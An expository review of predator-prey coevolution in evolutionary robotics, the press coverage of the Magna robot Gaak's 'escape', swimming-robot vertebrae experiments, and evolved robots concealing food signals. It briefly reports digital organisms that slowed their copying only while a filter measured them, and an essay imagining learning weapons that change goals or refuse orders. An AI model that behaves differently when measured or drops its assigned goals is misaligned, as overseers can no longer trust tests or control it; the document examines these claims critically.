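| Predators adopt A1 against B1 | They drive at the prey, which sits still or hides near a wall | A prey that hardly moves is easy to reach, especially from the rear sides, where it has no sensors |
| Prey switch to B2 | They drive fast and avoid both walls and predator | They are twice as fast as the predator |
| Predators switch to A2 | They stay in one area, watch, and attack only when the prey is well placed | A fast prey soon comes within reach |
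| Prey return to B1 | They sit still again | A predator that waits never comes to them |

Predators then do better with A1, and the cycle starts again:

A1 and B1 → A1 and B2 → A2 and B2 → A2 and B1 → A1 and B1

In the best of the ten runs, the prey discovered B2 at generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later and rediscovered it at generations 58 and 98. The predators used A2 from generation 10, abandoned it after 28 generations and returned to it at generation 57. The prey usually changed first, and the predators followed.

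The diagram simplifies the real behaviour. Each label covers many similar strategies, and each strategy beats another only with some probability. The prey's champions fell into two distinct groups, but the predators' champions formed a continuum between A1 and A2. Some prey found a compromise, circling slowly until they sensed the predator and then speeding away. This should work against both kinds of predator, but it failed when a predator came from one of the prey's blind sides and the prey noticed too late.

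Cycles of this kind also arise without Khepera robots. In *Exploring the coevolution of predator and prey morphology and behavior*, Olson, Hintze and colleagues (2016) let a simulated predator's field of view evolve while its prey evolved to swarm or scatter. A predator that saw n prey close together caught its target with probability 1/n. Swarming therefore protected prey from predators with a wide view, and predators evolved narrow vision in response. Narrow vision made swarming useless, so the prey scattered. Wide vision then became better again because predators with it found scattered prey sooner. In all 30 runs, swarms grew denser as the predator's view narrowed and less dense as it widened.

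*Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction* (2026) uses only mathematics, with no robots, to study two types of prey and two types of predator. Each type of predator eats only one type of prey. The paper describes cycles in which one type after another invades. The rarer prey has the advantage because its predator is also rare.

### The run on physical robots

Floreano and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with two real Kheperas. Both robots drew power through cables from a rotating bar above the arena, and metal rings around their bases detected collisions. Each population had only 20 individuals and evolved for 25 generations, which took about 40 hours. Prey scored more the longer they lasted and predators scored more the sooner they hit, a slight change from the win-or-lose rule.

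At generation 13, the best prey drove quickly around the arena, and the best predator attacked only when the prey was at a certain distance. By generation 20, the prey spun on the spot and dodged when the predator came close. The predator made a small circle after each miss and attacked again, until it happened to hit the prey on a side without sensors. Two generations later, the prey had gone back to racing along the walls. The predators had not needed to avoid walls for a few generations and had lost the ability, so they now crashed when they missed.

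Floreano and colleagues report that the physical robots showed only some of the behaviours seen in simulation, because real-world noise eliminated the more fragile ones. The two species' scores moved closer together and then apart, as in the simulations, but 25 generations were enough for only one such swing. The evidence that the same strategies keep returning comes from the simulations, some of which ran for 500 generations without either species gaining a permanent lead. Controllers evolved in simulation behaved differently when the team loaded them into real robots.

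In further simulations, the team measured the distance between the two robots. Prey selected for lasting a long time tended to stay away from the predator. Predators selected for quick catches often waited and struck when the prey was within range, rather than constantly trying to get close. A score for closeness, like the one in Chen and Gao's experiment, might have discouraged this ambush, and the designer could not have known what was lost.

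### Old champions, better eyes and more obstacles

One way to stop the robots from forgetting how to beat old strategies is to keep testing them against old opponents. Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew had proposed a "Hall of Fame" that preserves the best individual of every generation as a future opponent. Nolfi and Floreano ran ten more simulations in which each robot met ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations. In these simulations, the Master Tournament scores rose throughout and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before, but they kept them for longer and refined them.

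A Master Tournament only tests robots against opponents from the same run, so Nolfi and Floreano also matched the ten best Hall of Fame robots of each species against the ten best from the ordinary runs. The Hall of Fame robots tended to be more general, but their advantage was smaller than it appeared from the two sets of curves, and the results varied greatly from run to run.

The prey's poor senses may also have caused the cycling. A prey that can't see the predator coming can hardly refine its escape, so it may only be able to improve by changing its strategy completely. Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and went back to using opponents from the previous ten generations. Both species then improved over the generations, although the prey usually won.

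Adding the Hall of Fame to this version raised the Master Tournament scores further, but the robots evolved without it tended to do better in direct matches. Nolfi and Floreano attribute this to the archive gradually filling with old opponents, which leaves less and less pressure to beat the current ones.

The researchers also tested each robot in a more varied world of five arenas of different sizes, some with cylindrical obstacles and one with a dividing wall. Skill at avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does, so a sudden change of strategy that destroys it should hurt performance more. Average performance rose only slightly, and only in the first 20 generations, although a few runs improved for longer.

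### Training against an opponent that never changes

Coevolution might still be useful if it produced robots that ordinary evolution could not. To test this, Nolfi and Floreano froze the best coevolved robots and evolved one new population against each. In all the set-ups described so far, the new robots quickly evolved to beat their frozen opponent.

One-sided evolution, in which predators evolve against a prey that no longer changes, failed only after the researchers made the task harder. They removed the cameras, put a lamp on each robot and let both species use light sensors in a larger arena with 13 obstacles. The prey evolved to wait until the predator was about 10 centimetres away and then drive away. In 8 of 10 attempts, predators evolved against one of these frozen prey caught it less than 15% of the time. Predators that had evolved together with the prey caught the best prey at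 least 25% of the time in 9 of 10 runs.

The difference comes from how evolution starts. Random predators almost never catch an expert prey, so nearly all of them score zero and selection cannot favor the better ones. Nolfi and Floreano call this the bootstrap problem. In coevolution, the first predators meet equally clumsy prey, and the task becomes harder only as the prey improve. Only the predators gained this advantage. Prey evolved from scratch against a frozen predator could still become very good at escaping it.

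Nolfi and Floreano concluded from these tests that the cycle may not be a failure. If every strategy, however sophisticated, has a simple counter-strategy, then perhaps no predator can be good against all prey, and the best a population can do is switch to whatever beats its current opponent.

Two recent studies show what happens when only one side adapts. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), flocking prey evolved against predators with fixed hunting strategies. The prey improved, and their movement rules converged within each run, though not always on the same rules across runs. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), attackers and defenders learned together and went through a series of counter-strategies much like those in Nolfi and Floreano's experiments. When the experimenters stopped one side from adapting, the other soon stopped developing new strategies.

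### Filtering out opportunists

For two decades after the Khepera experiments, researchers found no long-lasting progress in robots of this kind. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, argue that the problem lies in what they call opportunistic variations, which are mutations that help against present opponents but make a robot worse against others. They distinguish three kinds of progress:

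- Local progress is improvement against current opponents.
- Historical progress is improvement against opponents from the past.
- Global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including ones the robot has never met.

A population can make local progress forever while it goes round in a cycle.

The algorithm keeps 80 predators and 80 prey. For 100 generations it evolves ten robots of one species against ten opponents, chosen to be strong and to have different weaknesses. It then tests the ten evolved robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80 of the 90. A robot whose strategy works only against the ten opponents it evolved with does badly against the other 70, so the algorithm discards it. Machine-learning engineers use the same idea when they test a model on examples that were not in its training data. Every 500 generations, the algorithm switches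 to evolving the other species.

Simione and Nolfi ran this five times, for 150,000 generations each, with larger simulated robots that could see in all directions and slowed down as they tired. The final predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The final prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own time and about 0.9 against the early predators. Predators kept improving against opponents from the end of the run, which they had not yet met, until about generation 80,000, and prey did so until about generation 120,000. When all robots evolved against all opponents without the filter, they showed neither historical nor global progress.

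Simione and Nolfi also found that the robots' movements became more complex, measured by how much their speed and direction kept changing. Prey learned to drive both forwards and backwards, and to switch between the two when cornered. A second set of runs with an obstacle in the middle of the arena gave similar results. The obstacle did not help the plain version, so a richer environment seems to matter less than it appeared to in the 1998 experiments.

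Nolfi later tested the Hall of Fame, now called the Archive method, against three alternatives in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025). Each method had ten runs and the same amount of computing. The table gives the average score of each method's champions against the champions of all four methods.

| Method | Opponents | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Past champions of a single evolving line | 0.282 | 0.511 |
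| Maxsolve* | Past champions, minus some that others outperform | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | Past champions of ten lines evolving side by side | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Current opponents, with opportunists filtered out | 0.572 | 0.720 |

All four methods, including the plain archive, produced global progress in the long run. Only the Generalist method, a revised form of the 2019 algorithm, improved in every phase, while the others sometimes got worse. The robots in this study had controllers with memory, updated by a newer evolutionary method, so the results do not show why the archive worked better than in 1998.

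Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 champion prey from the other methods, which weakens the idea that a predator can only be good against its current prey. But specialised weaknesses remained. One otherwise effective predator spun harmlessly on the spot whenever a certain prey moved back and forth in front of it. Nolfi and Floreano's simple counter-strategies had become harder to find, but they still existed.

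### Cycles and arms races in programs

A very different system gives similar results. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote the mutations, and simulated battles decided which programs survived. In each round, the system evolved a new program to beat earlier champions, which no longer changed.

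Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three programs in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. They found 77% fewer cycles when each new program had to face the champions of up to ten previous rounds instead of only the latest. They also tested the evolved programs against 317 human-written programs that had played no part in their evolution. The share of these that an average evolved program could beat or tie rose from round to round, even when it had trained against only the latest champion, so cycling and real progress can occur together.

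In coevolution, the lead changes hands in a cycle as well as in an arms race, but papers often report an arms race as soon as it does. In *PopuLoRA* (2026), for instance, some language models set problems and others try to solve them, and each group repeatedly catches up with the other, which shows that both keep adapting. To show an arms race in the stricter sense, the researchers would have to test the later models against the earlier ones.

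Whether an escalation happens can depend on chance. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (2025) describes a simulated battle in which one side's use of an attack on the weakest archer rose from 0% to 40%, while the other side's use of healing for archers rose from 1% to 30%. This escalation appeared in one run but not in either of the two repetitions.

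### When energy decides who hunts

In the Khepera experiments, the experimenters decided which robots were predators and which were prey. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) describes a duel in which either robot can become the hunter. Two simulated robots, similar to Kheperas, start on opposite sides of a room that contains food. Moving uses energy, and food restores it. When the robots collide, the one with more energy wins. Each robot senses the difference between its own energy and its opponent's, so it can flee when it has less and attack after eating.

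Stanley and Miikkulainen evolved the controllers with NEAT, which starts with the simplest possible networks and lets mutations add neurons and connections. New structures usually make a network worse at first, so NEAT groups similar networks and lets them compete mainly with each other until they have had time to improve. Each network played 24 games, against four current champions and eight from a Hall of Fame. The researchers ran 13 simulations with growing networks and 20 with networks that could not grow, each for 500 generations. The growing networks found more sophisticated strategies.

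UT Austin's *NEAT Robot Competitive Coevolution Demo* follows one preliminary run. Champions from generations 20 and 50 saved energy by sitting still, so nothing happened when they met. The first good strategy appeared around generation 80, when the robots collected food, approached each other cautiously and made small movements that could tempt the opponent into wasting energy. By generation 221, the leading robot ate enough food before it attacked. A champion from generation 313 beat an earlier leader by exploiting this habit. It waited while its opponent went for the second-to-last piece of food, then took the last piece.

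The best robot of generation 313 won 532 of 1,000 games against the best of generation 210 and lost 448. It won 599 and lost 313 against the best of generation 95, so the later strategies had not simply returned to earlier ones. These results are good evidence of historical progress in that run, but weaker evidence of global progress, because all the robots descended from the same two populations.

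The duel still had an explicit fitness function. A robot scored a point for each win, and energy served only to decide the winner. Robots could not starve, and eating did not let them reproduce. They evolved to hunt when strong and retreat when weak because these habits won games.

### When predators and prey reproduce in their own world

In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) used implicit selection instead. They ran the experiment in Avida, a system in which small programs called digital organisms carry their own instructions as a genome and copy themselves. The organisms lived on a grid of 251 by 251 cells, and each could reproduce only after consuming ten units of food. A mutation could give an organism an attack instruction, and an organism that made a kill counted as a predator from then on. It gained a tenth of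 the food its victim had eaten, so it had to catch several prey for each offspring.

Wagner and colleagues evolved 30 populations with predators and 30 without, for about 19,500 prey generations each. To measure progress, they released predators from the middle of a run among prey from different times. The predators attacked early prey most often and late prey least often. They also tested predators from different times on prey from the middle of the run, and later predators attacked more often than earlier ones. Both species had therefore improved, which had not happened on average in the original Khepera runs.

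The prey sometimes improved without becoming more complex. Wagner and colleagues measured complexity as the share of an organism's actions that depended on its senses. For long periods this share hardly changed while the prey became steadily harder to catch. During these periods the prey evolved new combinations of moving and turning that were no more complicated than the old ones. Wagner and colleagues call this a "strategy chase". In the Khepera cycle, populations returned to where they had started, but here 27 of the 30 became fast-moving and stayed that way.

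Prey that evolved with predators also became better at finding food. When the experimenters stopped prey from sensing food, those that had evolved with predators lost about 10% of their fitness, while those from predator-free populations lost less than 1%. The descendants of hunted prey usually took over when the two groups competed without predators. Wagner and colleagues think instructions for sensing and fleeing predators had become useful for sensing and fetching food. The program kept predators from eating the prey to extinction by making every attack fail when there were fewer than 700 prey.

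In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, Kachler and Miras (2023) tried something similar with simulated spider-shaped robots built from blocks and motors. The simulated world held 30 robots. They could all already walk, and evolution changed a small network that controlled each robot's steering and which of two "tags" it wore. A robot could see only opponents with its own tag, so a prey robot could become invisible to a predator by changing tags.

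When a predator caught a prey, the prey died and the predator's offspring took over the prey's body. At intervals the hungriest predator died, and its body went to the offspring of the nearest prey, if one was close enough. The program also filled a third of the vacant bodies with random controllers. The random controllers added variation and gave Kachler and Miras a baseline. If inheritance brought no benefit, about 66% of both the successful predators and the captured prey should have inherited their controllers.

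Over ten runs, 72.5% of the predators that caught something had inherited controllers, so selection had apparently improved them. Among captured prey the figure was 65%, almost exactly what chance would give. Kachler and Miras suggest that the rules for reproduction explain the difference. Predators reproduced by hunting well, but prey reproduced by being near a predator when the predator died, and they might be there because they were good at staying just out of reach or because they had failed to get away.

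The 65% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Prey did not age, and they died only when a predator caught them, apart from occasional random deaths when predators were scarce. Even skilful prey would probably be caught eventually, so the share of inherited controllers among captured prey should approach their share among births, however long the prey survived. The robots' movements are more informative. Predators closed in on prey at an average of 1.95 centimetres per second, while prey moved away at 0.67. About half the time, prey with inherited controllers escaped no faster than prey with random ones.

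Kachler and Miras therefore do not claim that coevolution took place. They recommend letting prey earn reproduction through an explicit achievement, as the predators did. They had not tested that rule or made prey age, so they could not tell whether the lack of the rule or the lack of aging had held the prey back.

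## The Magna robots and the predator that left its enclosure

In 2002 Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, built a colony of robots that had to find or catch their own power, which none of the physical robots described so far had to do. British television viewers already knew him as a judge on *Robot Wars*, a contest between remote-controlled fighting machines. His exhibit, "Living Robots", opened on 27 March at Magna, a science centre in Rotherham, South Yorkshire. It made news as far away as Australia that June, when a predator named Gaak got out of a pen and reached the entrance to the car park.

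### Feeding and breeding at Magna

The prey robots recharged by parking under a "tree" of bright white lights, which powered their solar panels. The predators were larger, had metal fangs, and could recharge only by catching a prey robot and draining its battery. A Khepera predator gained only a point for a catch. Each kind of Magna robot recognised the other through infrared sensors, and a neural network turned the readings into movement.

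The robots still relied on people to reproduce. The Independent's *It's life, Jim, but not as we know it*, a preview of the exhibit, explains that staff would periodically take half the "genes" from each of the two robots with the most energy and program them into the weakest robot, replacing its controller. Stored energy was therefore an explicit fitness function, although the article describes the robots as evolving "free from human intervention".

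*Learning Autonomic Robots* (Daath, 2002) announced the project on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, where a reader's summary of Magna's publicity gave a different breeding rule. Robots that survived to a certain age uploaded their control settings to a central computer, which paired the survivors at random, mixed their settings and added mutations. The two rules would create different selection pressures. If only the two robots with the fullest batteries breed, a predator gains by taking as much energy as it can. If every survivor breeds equally, a cautious robot that takes just enough energy to survive does as well as one that takes more.

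Reports also differ on the number of robots. The Independent's preview lists five predators and six prey, 11 in total, but its June report on Gaak gives 12. The extra robot may have been a spare or a later addition. Daath gives 15 predators and six prey, though the 15 may be a mistake for 5.

Sharkey hoped the robots would come to behave like animals. The NZ Herald mentioned pack hunting and herding as possibilities when the exhibit opened. Sharkey did not expect packs soon, and told The Independent that the predators would probably begin by fighting each other off to get at the prey. He also wanted to develop robots for dangerous work such as space exploration, where conditions change and a fixed program may fail. The project had a budget of £500,000 and was to run for two years.

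There seems to be no published technical account of the exhibit and no measured result from it. It is not known how often staff replaced a controller, how many generations passed or whether later predators caught more prey. Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars for real* (2002), which summarises a BBC story, reports that the scientists called the project an "evolutionary arms race". Testing early robots against later ones would show whether an arms race took place, but no report mentions such tests. The colony was also so small, with five predators, that a single lucky catch could decide which controller the staff copied.

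The exhibit was also a show, with half-hour performances in a 500-seat auditorium where visitors could cheer on a favourite. In cs4fn's interview *Robot Wars*, Sharkey said he liked working in a museum because the public could see research "warts and all", but that it had to be "entertaining and dramatic as well". Several Slashdot readers thought that this left little room for science, and that a simulation would have been cheaper. Another replied that real wheels slip and real sensors fail, so a physical chase can turn out differently from a simulated one. That is a fair reason to use robots, but it doesn't make up for the missing measurements.

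### Fifteen minutes in June

The main account of the incident is *Robot learns how to escape from exhibition* (Higgens, 2002), published in The Independent on 20 June. The day before, staff had taken Gaak out of the arena. The blog post *Robot on the run* quotes a longer version from the Australian newspaper The Age, which includes the detail that the robot needed minor repairs. Sharkey said he was away for 15 minutes. When he came back, Gaak had left its small makeshift paddock. It had gone down an access slope and out through the front door, and it had reached the main entrance to the car park when a visitor, Dan Lowthorpe, nearly drove into it.

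Neither version mentions anyone who saw the robot leave the pen. Higgens writes that it "forced its way out", but Sharkey apparently concluded this from finding the pen empty. The versions in The Independent and The Age share whole sentences, so they count as one source.

The distance is less impressive than it sounds, because Gaak only had to keep moving and not get stuck. Even the much smaller Khepera predator, at its top speed of 80 millimetres per second, would cover 72 metres in 15 minutes.

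Press reports made the escape sound more deliberate. The Independent described the robot as learning how to escape in its headline and as making a "bid for freedom" in the article. The Age's headline was *'Thinking' Robot In Escape Bid*, according to the blog lemonodor, whose author responded to the article's opening sentence with "Uh huh." On Slashdot, jerkychew (2002), in *"Living robot" Escapes Lab*, wrote that the machine had broken free from its "cage". One commenter said it wanted to get out and was roughly as intelligent as an animal. Another replied that it had no concept of being detained and had probably just started moving and ended up outside.

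Sharkey's own remarks supported both readings. He told Higgens that all the robots had learnt a lot since March and were "becoming more intelligent by the day", and that everyone was surprised Gaak had been able to find its way out. But he also joked that the robots were harmless and "won't be taking over just yet". In the cs4fn interview he was much more sceptical about machine minds. He could not see how an inorganic object would ever feel or be aware of anything, and he thought that a robot could neither be creative nor tell a lie.

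A year later, Magna lost another robot, the "Flyborg", a four-metre balloon with a computer that steered it around obstacles. Seb (2003), in *Flyborg*, told a mailing list that a balloon "controlled by an onboard AI has escaped" and that Magna was offering a £15,000 reward. A news story reposted as *The robots are loose!... Well, one, anyway* also used the word "escaped", but it reported that a freak gust had carried the balloon off while two technicians were moving it, so the escape required no decision by the robot.

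### What could have taken Gaak outside

At least five explanations fit the published facts. Sensor logs and repeat trials could have distinguished between them, but there is no sign that anyone collected the logs or ran the trials.

| Explanation | How Gaak would have got out | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering | It kept driving and bumping until part of the pen gave way | Robots with random controllers get out of the same pen about as often |
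| Obstacle avoidance | It turned away from nearby surfaces, which led it through a gap and along the passage | It takes a new route when someone moves the gap, and the logs show a turn at each surface |
| Attraction to light or infrared | It drove towards daylight or something warm, as it would towards prey | It follows a lamp or heater wherever someone puts one |
| Learning | Its controller had changed during its own weeks in the arena | A copy with the original connection strengths stays in the pen |
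| An evolved tendency to leave | It inherited a habit that had helped its ancestors | Later generations get out more often than the controllers saved from March |

Wandering and obstacle avoidance together would be enough to explain the robot's escape. A robot that has evolved to avoid collisions, as the maze robots did, will follow a corridor to its end if nothing stops it. The pen was also improvised, unlike the arena, which Magna had built to hold the robots.

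It is also plausible that sunlight or a warm engine attracted Gaak. Seeking light was a behavior of the prey robots, and Gaak was a predator, but predators looked for prey by infrared, and sunlight and warm engines are both strong sources of it. Whether Gaak's sensors would have responded to them depends on how the team had built and tuned the sensors.

An evolved tendency to leave is the least likely of the five. It would have spread only if robots that left an enclosure gained more energy or survived longer than those that stayed. All the lights and prey were inside the arena, so a predator that got out would have starved. Selection could still have favoured restlessness, because a predator that keeps moving when it senses no prey will probably find some sooner. A restless robot put into an empty pen would drive until it found a way out, without having evolved a tendency to leave.

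A single incident also doesn't show how often robots stayed where staff had put them. Suppose Gaak got out of the pen in 18 of 20 trials. If a robot with a random controller got out in 17, the cause would be the pen. If that robot never got out, the cause would be something in Gaak's controller, and it would be worth asking whether learning or inheritance had produced the difference only in that case.

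### From the car park to the battlefield

The story reappeared in 2016 in an essay about learning weapons, first on a Stockholm blog about the ethics of war and then on a University of Oxford politics blog. In the essay, Gaak moves along a barrier, finds a gap, goes through it and crosses the car park "to the M1 motorway". The 2002 report mentions no gap. In that version, the robot forces its way out and nearly collides at the car park entrance with the car of a visitor arriving to see the exhibit. The essay gives no source for the new details.

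The essay uses Gaak to show that learning machines are unpredictable. It argues that nobody can adequately test a weapon that keeps changing after the test, and that a machine able to change its sub-goals might one day change its goals. Such a machine might then refuse just orders, or carry out unjust ones because it had learned they were expedient. The essay acknowledges there was no evidence of learning weapons in combat at the time.

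The argument about testing is reasonable, but Gaak gives it little support, because a robot with a completely fixed program could also have driven out of a flimsy pen. Nothing in the reports suggests that Gaak's goals had changed, or that it was trying to preserve itself, as some researchers expect advanced AI systems to do for other reasons. The incident better illustrates a simpler safety mistake. The staff had a secure arena, but they left a working robot in a temporary pen that nobody seems to have tested. The same mistake is possible with any autonomous machine, whether or not it learns.

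### Swimming robots and the origin of backbones

A group at Vassar College in New York State used physical predator and prey robots to study why early fish evolved vertebrae. Those fish are extinct, and fossils don't show how they behaved. In *Testing biological hypotheses with embodied robots*, Roberts, Hirokawa and colleagues (2014) tested whether selection for feeding and fleeing was enough to increase the number of vertebrae.

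Their prey robot, Preyro, was a round plastic food container with a flexible tail, modelled on a jawless fish that lived about 400 million years ago. It swam towards a lamp that represented food. When an infrared sensor on either side detected something close, Preyro swung its tail hard to turn and dart away. The predator, Tadiator, steered towards an infrared beacon on the prey. Roberts and colleagues matched Tadiator's speed and agility to Preyro's, then left it unchanged so that every generation faced the same threat.

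The team wrote both behaviours into the program, and evolution could change only three traits:

- the number of vertebrae, from 0 to 11
- the width of the tail fin, from 0 to 50 millimetres
- the distance at which the prey detected a predator, from 10 to 60 centimetres

Each backbone was a rod of hardened gelatine with plastic rings glued around it. Adding rings shortened the flexible joints between them and made the tail stiffer. The researchers built the tails by hand because simulating a bending body in moving water is difficult, and a simulator may allow things that are physically impossible.

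Each generation had six genotypes, or combinations of the three traits. The team made three tails for each and tested every tail in three trials, which came to 54 trials of three minutes each per generation. One prey and the predator swam in a tank 3.2 metres across. Fitness combined five measurements:

fitness = speed − distance from the lamp + distance from the predator + peak acceleration + number of escapes

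Each term is a z-score, the number of standard deviations a genotype is above or below that generation's average. A genotype one standard deviation faster than average gains 1 point, and one that stays a standard deviation further from the lamp than average loses 1. The best three genotypes contributed six, four and two sets of genes to the next generation. A program mutated these 12 sets and paired them at random.

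After ten rounds of selection, the average number of vertebrae had risen from 4.7 to 5.7. Most of the increase came early, and the average held steady from the seventh generation. The tail fin first narrowed and then widened. The detection distance rose, levelled off and then fell. The group's earlier conference abstract on the same kind of experiment, *Simulating Evolutionary Processes*, instead reported a significant overall decrease in detection sensitivity.

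An increase of one vertebra could occur by chance in a population of six. When the researchers ran the breeding program three times without selection, the traits sometimes changed by as much as they had in the robots. The team therefore divided each generation's change into three parts: direct selection on vertebrae, selection on other traits that accompanied them, and chance. Direct selection alone accounted for the first increase. In the next generation, direct selection was almost absent, and the other two causes produced the rise. Later, direct selection repeatedly switched between favouring more vertebrae and favouring fewer, and Roberts and colleagues thought this might mean the population had reached an optimum.

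Earlier tests of the tails make an optimum near six vertebrae plausible. A swimming robot's speed fell by about 20% and its peak acceleration by about 30% when the number of vertebrae went from six to seven. But the fitness formula rewarded speed and acceleration directly, so it would favour about six vertebrae even if the predator made little difference. Only two of the formula's five terms, distance from the predator and number of escapes, measured the encounter. The team measured acceleration after the encounter, with the predator out of the water.

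A matching run without the predator would have shown the predator's effect. The review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the nearest comparison, an older experiment in which three robots with evolving tails competed only to reach and circle a light. Roberts and colleagues report that a reanalysis of that experiment ruled out better feeding alone as the reason for stiffer backbones. But the older robots had one light sensor instead of two and a different fitness formula, so the predator was not the only difference between the experiments.

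Because the predator never changed, the team could see directly from the raw measurements whether the prey improved. The improvement was uneven. The prey's average speed dropped and only returned to its starting level in the tenth generation, and for most of the experiment they stayed further from the lamp than at the start. Their peak acceleration improved more consistently, and from the eighth generation they also kept further from the predator than at the start.

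Robohub's *Evolving swimming robots to study the origins of extinct vertebrates* suggests that arms races could have led to innovations like vertebrae. The experiment did not test that idea, because only the prey evolved. Roberts and colleagues list a coevolving predator as one possible improvement. They also stress that they ran the full experiment only once, although a shorter preliminary run had produced nearly the same early rise in vertebrae. They call their result a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning that selection for feeding and fleeing could have increased the number of vertebrae in early fish, but the experiment cannot establish that it did.

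## Evolved robots and programs that appeared to deceive

People who argue that machines can evolve deception often cite two experiments. In one, robots in Lausanne, Switzerland, competed for room at a food source while their lights revealed where the food was. In the other, small self-copying programs got past a filter meant to delete every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. They copied slowly while the filter was measuring them and fast the rest of the time.

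Whether either result shows deception depends on what "deception" means. In the loosest sense, a behaviour is deceptive if it misleads whoever responds to it, leaving them worse off or with a false measurement. A stricter sense requires that selection favoured the behaviour because it misleads, so that it would not have spread if nobody had responded to it. In everyday speech, deception also requires intent, meaning that the deceiver has some idea of what the other party will believe and acts to produce that belief.

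### Blue lights in a crowded arena

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put ten robots at a time in an arena 3 metres square, with a food source and a poison source that glowed the same red. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc beneath each one. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. Each robot could see in all directions and could light up a blue ring around its body without losing points. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away from it.

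The controller was the same simple kind as the maze robot's, with 30 connections and an extra output for the light. Each population had 100 colonies of ten robots and evolved in simulation for 500 generations. The evolved controllers then produced the same behaviour in real robots.

The team compared four treatments, with 20 populations in each. The members of a colony were either clones or unrelated, and the program bred either the 200 best robots or all 200 robots from the 20 best colonies. Control populations evolved with the robots' lights disabled.

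In three treatments, colonies with working lights found food more efficiently than the controls, but unrelated robots selected individually did significantly worse with lights than without. These robots tended to light up when far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues called this a deceptive strategy. They suggested that attraction to the light had evolved first, because crowds of randomly flashing robots formed around the food, and that robots then evolved to exploit this attraction by flashing elsewhere.

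### Why the food area went dark, and why it stayed slightly lit

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process in detail in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again used 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, bred the best 20% of the 1,000 individuals and ran 20 populations for 500 generations.

The researchers first made every robot flash blue light at random, half the time, wherever it was. From the third generation on, the blue light was brighter near the food because robots that found food stayed there. After generation 9, robots were significantly attracted to blue light, which had become a cue to the food even though no robot was signalling.

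The researchers then let the flashing evolve. To measure how much the light gave away, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from bluest to darkest and recorded how often the food lay in each. If those shares are p₁ to p₄, then

information = (log 4 + Σ p log p) ÷ log 4

The result is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the bluest. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. Food that was in the four quarters 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% of the time would give that value, so even then the light was only a rough guide to where the food was.

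After that, robots that flashed less at the food had an advantage, for the following reasons:

1. A robot that flashes at the food attracts others.
2. The newcomers compete for the eight places and may push it away, which costs it points.
3. A robot that stays dark keeps its place for longer and is more likely to be among the best 20%.
4. The robots it keeps away are unrelated to it, so their losses do not reduce the number of copies of its own genes.

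The share of time that robots spent flashing at the food fell from half to about one eighth. By generation 53 they were significantly less likely to flash there than at the poison.

The decline in flashing stopped short of zero because selection against flashing weakened as it became rarer. In an invented example, robots are strongly attracted to blue, and flashing at the food brings in a competitor in 40 of 100 trials. If a robot loses 50 points each time a competitor arrives, flashing lowers its score by an average of 20 points per trial. Once most robots have stopped flashing at the food, blue light is a weak sign of food, and attraction to it weakens. If flashing now brings in a competitor in only 4 of 100 trials, it lowers the score by an average of 2 points, which an unlucky starting position could easily outweigh. Mutation keeps producing robots that flash, and selection is too weak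 to remove them all.

In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed at the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment, flashing at the food fell by another third, but the light was as informative as before because more robots were now at the food. Selection against flashing was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue, as the explanation predicts. However, the correlation was weak, averaging 0.13, and was significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

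The paper's own terms, "conceal" and "suppression", fit its findings better than "deceive". The food disc covered only 2.4% of the arena. If robots spend half their time on the disc and flash 12% of the time there but 50% of the time elsewhere, the disc would still have about ten times as much blue light per unit area as the rest of the floor. Blue light therefore remained a weak but real clue to the food's location, and robots stayed slightly attracted to it to the end. The paper reports that flashing decreased more near the food than elsewhere, and it describes no increase elsewhere that would suggest a lure.

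*The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009) defines a signal as deceptive if receivers end up worse off than if they had not perceived it. The 2007 experiment provides better evidence that the lights misled other robots, because colonies with lights did worse than colonies without them. But the two sets of colonies had evolved separately and may have differed in other ways. A more direct test would be to block the view of blue in robots that had evolved with lights and see whether they did better.

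### Helping relatives

Clones selected by colony behaved very differently. In 12 of the 20 populations, they flashed at the food and were attracted to blue. In the other eight they flashed at the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue. Populations that flashed at the food scored higher, averaging 260 against 197. Even so, no population switched in the last 200 generations, because changing the signal without changing the response would have ruined the communication.

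In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller varied relatedness in five steps, from groups of eight unrelated robots to groups of eight clones, with 30 populations at each step. The program always bred the best individuals. More closely related robots foraged better, and their lights indicated more reliably where the food was.

This study also had the most useful control, a set of robots that evolved without being able to see blue light, so their flashing could not affect other robots. Among unrelated robots, the lights of those that could see blue were significantly less reliable than the lights of those that could not. Unreliable signals therefore evolved because of their effect on other robots, not just through random change.

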